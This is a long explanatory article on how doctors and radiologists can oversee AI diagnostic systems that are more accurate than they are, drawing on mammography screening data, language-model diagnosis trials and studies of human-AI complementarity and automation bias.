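# How experts can supervise AI systems that outperform them in their own field

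## What does it mean for AI to outperform experts, and why is it then hard to supervise?

Oversight of an AI system is the ability of a person or institution to notice when the system is wrong and correct or stop it. In medicine, this duty usually falls on the specialist whose work the system does. For example, a radiologist checks the software that reads X-rays, and a physician checks the software that proposes a diagnosis. This arrangement relies on the specialist being the better judge, which is no longer true for some tasks.

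A radiologist may find nothing on a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts of a woman with no symptoms, while an AI system scores the same image high enough to flag a possible cancer. By law and custom, a radiologist must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the system finds more cancers than the radiologist does over many thousands of women, the person making the final decision is, on average, less accurate than the system. A radiologist who overrules the system at every disagreement loses any advantage it offers, but one who always defers to it is no longer checking anything, and the system's mistakes reach the patient.

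Researchers call it under-reliance when she overrules a correct output and over-reliance when she accepts a wrong one. When she decides, she cannot tell which error she risks, because it may take years to learn the truth about the woman.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a reader clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged or recalled people who have the disease.

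An AI system for mammograms produces a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and whoever installs it chooses the operating point, the score above which it flags a case. A lower operating point catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Any comparison between the AI and a radiologist therefore applies to the AI at one operating point.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The images came from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70, most of whom had attended screening in 2015 and 2016. The NHS uses double reading, in which two readers assess each examination. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel makes the final decision. Some services also arbitrate every case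 that either reader wants to recall. The study compared the AI mainly with the first reader's original decision.

| | First reader | AI | Programme as run (two readers and arbitration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% | about 47% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% | about 97% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 55 | 65 | 40 |
| Cancers among the women recalled, per 1,000 | 7.54 | 9.33 | 8.03 |
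| Positive predictive value | about 14% | about 14% | about 20% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the counts that Kelly and colleagues report. Compared with the first reader, the AI would have recalled ten more women in every thousand, and nearly two of those ten had cancer. That is a higher share than among the women the first reader recalled, of whom one in seven had cancer. A radiologist who only lowered her threshold would expect to find cancer in a smaller share of her extra recalls than of her usual ones, so recalling more women does not fully explain the AI's lead.

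The AI compares less well in the last column. The NHS programme never relies on a single reader, and two readers with arbitration recalled only 40 women per thousand. The AI alone would have recalled 25 more women per thousand and caught 1.3 more cancers, or about one extra cancer for every nineteen extra recalls. Kelly and colleagues had set the operating point to favour sensitivity. Their later analysis suggested that a stricter setting, matched to human specificity, could reduce false alarms and keep detection competitive, though not necessarily superior.

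Their formal result is that the AI was superior to the first reader in sensitivity and "non-inferior" in specificity, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here five percentage points. Because almost nobody in the population has cancer, a five-point drop in specificity would mean about 49 extra false alarms per thousand women, on top of the roughly 47 that the first reader raised. The actual difference from the first reader was under one point. Kelly and colleagues caution that specificity can mask differences that matter to patients.

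About six in seven of the women the AI flags in the table do not have cancer, and the share with cancer is probably even lower among flagged women whom the radiologist has cleared. So a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, even if the AI is much better than she is at reading mammograms. But if she dismisses every such flag, she will miss the extra cancers the AI finds. Counting how often each of them is right ignores the fact that a missed cancer can kill a woman, while a needless recall means some tests and some weeks of worry.

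### Who decides what the right answer was

To score an AI or an expert, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the truth about each case. If a panel of radiologists supplies that standard, the AI loses a point whenever it disagrees with the panel, even when the AI is right and the panel is wrong. Such a study can show that the AI agrees with the panel, or agrees with it more often than another radiologist does, but not that the AI is better than the panel.

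A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the suspicious spot, solves only part of the problem, because women have one after a recall, and human readers decide on the recalls. If the AI flags a woman and the readers clear her, nobody takes tissue, and the flag counts as a false alarm. Researchers can address this by waiting to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. Kelly and colleagues followed the records for 39 months, which covers the three-year gap between NHS screens and allows for some delay. That let them count cancers found at the next screen as well as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one.

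The AI's measured sensitivity depends heavily on the standard used. It was 91.3% when the standard counted only the cancers that doctors diagnosed through the original screen, but 54.1% on the same images when the standard included the 39-month follow-up. The first figure is less useful for comparing the AI with doctors, because the human programme would score 100% on that standard by definition.

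The published counts show where the difference arises. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were diagnosed through the original screen, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 appeared at the next round. The AI flagged about 800 of the first group, 84 of the interval cancers and 198 of the next-round cancers. So it missed roughly 76 cancers that the human programme had diagnosed and flagged roughly 282 that the programme had not. Under the shorter standard, all of those 282 flags would have counted as errors.

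Long follow-up also distorts the results. Some tumours did not yet exist on the day of the screen, which lowers everyone's measured sensitivity. Some of the AI's hits must also be due to chance. It flagged 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 19 of the 336 women with interval cancers by chance. It flagged 84 of them (25%). Chance flags should fall on the wrong breast about half the time, which would be nine or ten women. Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues report that 12% of the flagged interval cancers, about ten, were not in the breast the AI had marked. By this rough estimate, most of the 84 flags were real detections.

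It is harder to know whether acting on those flags would have helped. Nobody recalled the women in response to the AI, so nobody knows how often further tests at that time would have found the tumour. The researchers also excluded women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, and acknowledge that this may have removed some of the people whom screening already serves badly.

### Diagnosis from written cases

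Diagnostic reasoning by physicians is a much broader task than breast screening, which repeats one narrow question many thousands of times. The published gaps between AI and doctors are wider for diagnostic reasoning, but the comparisons are also less like ordinary practice.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading idea, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work for consistency. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the system and the benchmark built for it. The benchmark uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as teaching puzzles for doctors. The doctor or AI system being evaluated starts with two or three sentences about the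 patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the real patient never had the test ordered, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model marks the final answer against the published diagnosis, and physicians who checked 112 answers disagreed with its marking on five.

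Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

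The second result addresses an obvious objection to the first, that hardly anyone has the diseases in a journal's puzzle section, but it doesn't address the objection about which doctors were tested. In the 2025 experiment, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The 2026 paper also used generalists working alone as its comparison. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out that real hospitals send such cases to specialists or to teams from several departments. Nori and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the whole range, and they ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. We can conclude from the gap between 83% and 36% that the system beats the kind of doctor who would refer the patient to a specialist, but we don't know whether it beats the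 specialist, who in many hospitals would be the one supervising it.

A second omission may be more serious for supervision. Every patient in the journal cases has a serious disease, so, as Nori and colleagues note, they could not measure false positives. A system that favours rare diagnoses would do well on such a test but might do a good deal of harm in a waiting room full of people with little wrong with them. Microsoft now plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the tool sorts emergency patients by urgency, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

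Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested AI on the records of real patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in final form in *Science* in April 2026) reports a series of experiments with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, two versions of a model from late 2024. One experiment used randomly selected records of patients who had come to the Boston emergency department. At three points (triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission), o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing their source, and in more than four out of five cases they could not tell whether a list came from o1 or a physician.

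*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases at triage, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes one patient for whom the model correctly proposed lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The published experiment covered 76 patients, so o1's lead over the better physician was nine patients. In the preprint, which counted 79 cases, the lead shrank as more information became available, and by admission o1 was right in 79.7% of cases and the better physician in 75.9%.

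The doctors in this experiment gave second opinions on paper, without seeing the patients. Several scientists stress in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this is a small part of emergency medicine. One of them, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, points out that the paper does not analyze where or for whom the model fails. The model could have a good average whether its errors are spread evenly or clustered among the elderly or people who do not speak English.

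Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments has the reference-standard problem. The model had to decide what to do next for a patient in each of five cases, and its answers were scored using rules developed through a consensus process with 25 physicians. Its median score was 86%; physicians with ordinary reference works had scored 34% in an earlier study. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd doubts that the gap can be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. Even at face value, the result shows that the model came closer than most individual doctors to what a group of experts agreed on. These cases cannot show whether it would give better advice than the group.

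### Doing an expert's task better, and reporting what no expert can see

In all these studies the AI does a job that experts also do, so the supervisor has ways to check its output. A radiologist who missed a small tumour may well recognise it once the software draws a box around it, and a physician who had not thought of lupus can order a blood test for it.

Other systems report things that no expert can read from the same input. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists use it to judge the heart's rhythm and look for signs of a heart attack, but to examine the valves and pumping chambers they normally order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan. EchoNext, a system that researchers at Columbia University presented in *Nature* in 2025, detects signs of structural heart disease from the electrocardiogram alone. Its developers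 trained it on electrocardiograms labelled with the same patients' ultrasound results. Because ultrasound shows the heart's structure better, cardiologists' skill at reading electrocardiograms did not limit what the system could learn. The research digest 2 Minute Medicine reports that pairing electrocardiograms with magnetic resonance images of the heart also improved AI assessment of cardiovascular disease. Similarly, some pathology software can infer a property of a tumour from a slide even though no pathologist can see that property there.

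A cardiologist who takes a second look at a tracing that EchoNext has flagged may find it entirely ordinary, but that is very little evidence about whether the flag is right. This second look is what most people mean by a human check. She can test the flag by sending the patient for an ultrasound scan, but she can't send everyone the system has cleared, because much of its purpose was to spare people that scan.

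The mammography results also include both situations. The AI marked the precise lesion in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. In those cases, a radiologist could look at the marked spot and perhaps change her mind. In the rest, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. A conscientious radiologist who examined the marked area would find nothing, conclude that the AI had made a mistake, and clear a woman with cancer.

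### The average and the single case

In the NHS data the AI's advantage was uneven, so a supervisor could not simply defer to it on every kind of case. Among women attending for the first time, it recalled 7.1%, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and found slightly more cancers. Among women with earlier screens, it again found the most cancers but also recalled the most women. One likely reason is that the radiologist could compare the new images with the old ones, while this AI processes only the four views taken that day.

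The AI's recall rate also varied with the equipment. It recalled 10.9% of women on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer, and the researchers saw a similar shift when they later ran the system live in London. A supervisor who knew this would give less weight to flags on images from the newer machine, but she would be unlikely to guess it from the images alone.

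For smaller groups of patients, even the researchers could not say how the AI compares. Among women the NHS recorded as having mixed ethnicity, only 21 had cancer, and the AI's sensitivity for them was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison for any one group would need 150 to 200 cancers, or some 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A radiologist working alone will not gather that much experience of every group, and she hears about most of her own misses years later, if at all. She also cannot examine the system's reasons. The NHS software asks for a reason with each recall, but the AI does not currently supply one.

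Human readers are still useful. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI, and found that the human and AI together caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed. But the pair missed 40 that the two humans had caught, 35 of them of the more dangerous kinds. A supervisor who could pick out such cases would improve on the AI. In practice, people making the final decision also reject correct answers. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, report that arbitration panels in a companion study overruled correct AI recalls of 93 women with cancer. On six diagnostic cases from an older experiment, which Brodeur and colleagues reuse as a benchmark, the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 92% on its own, while physicians scored 74% without it and 76% with access to it.

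## When can a less accurate expert improve on a more accurate system?

An expert who makes more mistakes than an AI system can still improve its results, because she will be right in some cases where it is wrong. To do this, she has to overrule it in those cases without overruling it too often in the larger number of cases where it is right and she is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist has to answer a yes-or-no question about a scan. She forms her own view, looks at the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. If they agree, she has no reason to change her mind, so only the disagreements matter, and in each of those exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of the AI's errors that she corrects, among the cases she would get right alone. Let *b* be the share of the AI's correct answers that she overturns, among the cases she would get wrong alone. If P stands for a share of all cases,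 then:

final accuracy = P(AI right) + *a* × P(AI wrong, expert right) − *b* × P(AI right, expert wrong)

Her oversight raises accuracy only if *a* × P(AI wrong, expert right) is greater than *b* × P(AI right, expert wrong).

### A worked example

Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and the expert in 80%, and assume at first that their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. Only the AI is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the expert is right in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). They therefore disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI is right in 83% of those. Let *a* be the fraction of cases where only she is right in which she overrides the AI, and *b* the fraction of cases where only the AI is right in which she overrides it. Final accuracy is then 0.95 + 0.04*a* − 0.19*b*, so she improves on the AI only if *a* is more than 4.75 times *b*.

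An expert with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 raises accuracy slightly, to 95.5%. One with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 lowers it to 93.2%, even though she sticks to her view two and a half times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. An expert who can't tell these two cases apart has *a* equal to *b*, and would do best never to overrule the AI.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, since a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for everyone to see. Suppose instead that the expert and the AI have the same overall accuracies as before but are wrong together in 4% of cases.

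| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76% | 79% |
| Only the AI right | 19% | 16% |
| Only the expert right | 4% | 1% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 4% |
| Best possible final accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| *a* must exceed *b* by a factor of | 4.75 | 16 |

The expert with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, who improved on the AI when errors were independent, now reduces its accuracy to 94%.

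In both columns, cases where only the AI is right exceed cases where only the expert is right by 15 percentage points, the gap between their accuracies. The required ratio of *a* to *b* is therefore 1 plus that gap divided by P(AI wrong, expert right). A more accurate AI raises the ratio because it both widens the gap and leaves fewer errors to correct. If the AI reached 99% accuracy and the expert stayed at 80%, *a* would have to be nearly 25 times *b* even with independent errors.

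### Unequal costs and private information

These sums treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed disease is ten times worse, the expert needs far stronger grounds for dismissing one of the AI's flags than for adding her own. In the example with independent errors, suppose all the disagreements were cases that the AI had flagged and she wanted to clear. Overriding the AI correctly would only spare a patient some tests, while overriding it wrongly would leave a disease untreated, so *a* would have to be more than 47.5 times *b* for her to do more good than harm. If they were all cases that the AI had cleared and she wanted to flag, *a* would only have to exceed about half of *b*, which even an expert with no idea when to trust herself would achieve.

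The expert may also have evidence that the AI never received. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient's notes mention no persistent cough. A system that processes only the image cannot make that distinction. Earlier scans can help in the same way, as they probably did for the radiologists in the NHS mammography study.

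With private information of this kind, the expert is right in more of the cases where the AI is wrong. She can also tell which cases those are, so she can raise *a* without raising *b*. She loses this advantage if a later version of the system can also process the notes and the earlier scans.

### How different the errors need to be

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out what a person and a machine could achieve if a statistical model combined their answers. In their theory, each judge, human or machine, has a score for every possible label on an image. The correct label scores higher on average, by a larger margin for a more skilled judge, but all the scores include random noise. If the same images tend to mislead both judges, their noise is correlated.

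By their formula, the weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker judge's skill to the stronger's. For example, an expert with half the AI's skill, measured this way, adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. Above that correlation, a statistical model can again gain something by using the expert's answers to estimate the noise that she and the AI share, but a doctor probably couldn't do this in her head.

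To test the theory, Steyvers and colleagues asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and ran five image-recognition programs on the same photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. A person paired with a program could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, but only if the person and the program were about equally accurate. In theory, the accuracy gap could be only so large even if the correlation were zero.

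Confidence ratings helped considerably. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the judges' answers. Adding both judges' confidence and correcting for their habitual errors on each label raised that to 74.8%.

Medical experts may have less to add than these volunteers did, because an AI trained on radiologists' readings probably makes some of the same mistakes they do. The experiment also used a formula to combine the volunteers' judgments with the AI's, whereas a supervising doctor has to combine them herself.

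### What people achieve when they make the final decision

Many studies count AI assistance as a success if people do better with it than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this proves little when the AI is more accurate than the person, because anyone could pass the test by copying the AI's answers. A study of experts supervising such a system has to test whether the expert and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

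*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the people or the AI, whichever was better alone, by 0.23.

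The average covers two opposite results, as one would expect from the derivation. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46, but it fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an equally accurate AI. In classifying bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored only 55% alone and 69% with help. If the errors of people and the AI had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People with help therefore got most of the possible benefit on the birds,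 which they knew better than the AI did, but were less accurate than the AI alone on the reviews, which they knew less well. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves, though they cannot confirm this from their data.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. But being an expert made no significant difference to the outcome, and neither did seeing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which found benefits for teams. But those studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and seldom measured what happened to patients.

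### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

In one of the most detailed experiments with professionals, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probabilities, both, or neither. Some read the same case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so the experiment measured agreement with those specialists rather than with each patient's actual condition.

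The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen case with the abnormality a higher score than one without it. A statistical combination of the AI's score and the radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained information missing from the AI's score.

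They did not get that benefit themselves. Their estimates moved towards the AI's when they saw it, but on average came no closer to the panel's answer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average distance from the panel's answer, by 4%. The AI improved their readings when its score strongly indicated that there was no abnormality, and made them worse when its score was in the uncertain middle range. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would do no worse after seeing an uncertain score, because she could give it little weight.

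To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled the radiologist's final odds that an abnormality was present:

log(final odds) = *w* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *v* × log(odds from her own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist has already seen. Someone who reasons correctly has *w* and *v* both equal to 1. The radiologists' *v* was close to 1 but their *w* was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations.

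The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's score as wholly new evidence, although it was partly based on the same features of the X-ray they had just looked at. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that alone cannot make a radiologist worse than she would be without it, because her estimate still moves in the right direction, only not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, or 20%, because of a faint shadow. The AI's score should multiply the odds by 6 for someone who has not seen the image, but only by 2 for her, because the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow. Her odds should therefore rise to 2 to 4, or 33%. If she multiplies by 6 instead, she counts the shadow twice, arrives at 6 to 4, or 60%, and may order treatment the patient does not need.

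When the radiologist and the AI disagree, ignoring the overlap in what they detect has the opposite effect, and she doubts her own reading too little. The AI usually detects what she detects, so when it doesn't, she has more reason for doubt than an unrelated opinion would give her. Her habit of giving the AI too little weight makes this error worse.

Unfamiliarity with the tool does not easily explain these results. Before they began, the radiologists had studied the AI's track record and 50 example cases with its output, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that when radiologists reason this way, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to send many more to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

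### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment behind the GPT-4 scores mentioned earlier. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since superseded, along with their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

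The group with GPT-4 scored 76% and the unaided group scored 74%. The confidence interval for this difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, but the interval was wide (2 to 30) because the model answered only the same six cases, three times each.

Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting explains part of the gap. They had refined their own prompt beforehand, while nine of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used such a model at most once. Physicians may also have held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The marking scheme may also have favoured the model, since it awarded points for each relevant finding and the physicians were working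 under time pressure.

A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do next for the patients in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 did help in this trial, raising physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points while adding about two minutes per case. Physicians using GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025).

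Physicians will change their minds after seeing an AI system's advice. In one experiment, fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort, answered four questions and then revised their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Much of the gain came from one question, which only 12% had answered correctly at first. GPT-4 also had an easier task, because its text summary stated a subtle heart-tracing abnormality that the physicians had to spot for themselves. By May 2024, the same prompts sometimes produced the wrong answer to that question, and physicians who followed it would have gained nothing.

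#### Trials published in 2025 and 2026

The results of the later trials also conflict. Inselspital (2025), the university hospital in Bern, reported that diagnostic software in emergency departments had no measurable advantage over the usual process. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians in working primary care clinics made better decisions with a generative AI tool, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

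*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and showed the doctor suggestions. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors working without the assistant could not use any reference works either, so the trial does not show that the assistant is better than a search engine. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

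Almost all the benefit came in the harder cases and among the doctors who did worse alone. In the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. These differences are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues used the unaided results to decide which cases were hard and which doctors were weak.

The assistant also produced suggestions in the background when the doctors could not see them, so *a* and *b* can be roughly estimated from the published counts. Where its main suggestion was wrong, doctors put the right diagnosis first in 14 of 47 consultations without help but only 6 of 51 with help. They kept about 40% of the correct answers that the assistant lacked, which puts *a* near 0.4. Where the suggestion was right, they put a wrong diagnosis first in 26 of 73 consultations without help and 16 of 89 with it. About half of their own errors survived,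 which puts *b* near 0.5. With these values, they could not improve on the assistant. In the consultations with help, their first choice was right 56% of the time, and the assistant's main suggestion was right 64% of the time. Both estimates are very imprecise because the counts are small and the two groups of consultations differ. On the top-three measure, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the aided doctors and the assistant alone.

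In September 2026, a German-led team, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, released a preprint of the ALLIANCE trial. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in Europe as a medical product. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each worked on three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. Their leading diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with the software and 35.0% with conventional resources. The groups had started at 22.2% and 23.3%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Physicians using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those using conventional resources.

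But Prof. Valmed alone was also right only 33.3% of the time. A physician with a search engine did as well as the software, so the trial provides little evidence about supervising a superior system. It does show that a certified product may offer no more than the resources doctors already have, at least on three very difficult cases.

An earlier trial that also involved Knitza had a different result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that medical students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either students with conventional resources or the model alone. These students spent more than eight minutes on a case, while the physicians in ALLIANCE spent about a minute and a half. The extra time may not be the reason for the different result, because the model and the participants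 were different too. But the students presumably knew less rheumatology than the model, so to beat it they must have been checking its answers in some way.

### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and apparent gains when they created something such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not statistically different from zero). A treatment plan is more like a created text than a yes-or-no reading is, because a physician can take three good steps from the model and add a fourth of her own. This may be why GPT-4 helped more with management than with diagnosis, although the two trials also used different cases and marking.

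Experience with the system probably matters too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants saw the right answers as they went along. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session with no practice. When people saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people saw both, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate comes from only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

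If feedback makes the difference, screening is a poor place to learn, because a radiologist may wait years to find out whether she was right. Experience can still change her behaviour without feedback. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned which findings to trust, or they may only have begun to defer to the AI more. The rejection rate would fall in either case, so we would need to know which of the disputed scans really showed clots to tell a drop in *b* from a drop in *a*.

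An expert's confidence is an unreliable substitute for that feedback. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives calibration as the first condition for a team to outperform both its members, which means that people must be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In ALLIANCE, the physicians who used Prof. Valmed reported an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right 33% of the time, and their confidence had risen faster than their accuracy.

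A hospital could instead use past cases to find out where its experts add information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a method for this and applies it to chest X-rays. The method identifies groups of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart, then tests whether the radiologists' readings still predict the answer within each group. Where they do, a radiologist has a reason to overrule the AI that doesn't depend on how sure she feels.

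## How often do experts accept the system's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement. It causes harm when the system is wrong and the expert alone would have been right. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software.

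Experts who rely on an automated system can make two kinds of mistake. Psychologists call acting on a false alarm an error of commission, and missing a problem the system didn't flag an error of omission. A pilot may shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, or overlook a failing engine because no light did. In breast screening, a radiologist may recall a healthy woman because the AI marked a shadow, or send home a woman with cancer because it marked nothing. A radiologist can inspect a mark and decide that it is harmless, but without a mark she has to search the whole image for something she has little reason to expect.

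An expert who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it doesn't necessarily show bias toward the AI's answers. To measure that bias, researchers have to know what she would have decided without the AI, and several of the best-known experiments did not collect that information.

### Why experts go along with a wrong answer

One cause is anchoring. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Whether the advice comes from an AI may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

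Experts also search less of an image when software points to part of it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the tumour instead of 4.4. Their accuracy improved from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. A narrower search is part of how the AI helps, and it becomes a problem only when the AI has marked the wrong place or nothing.

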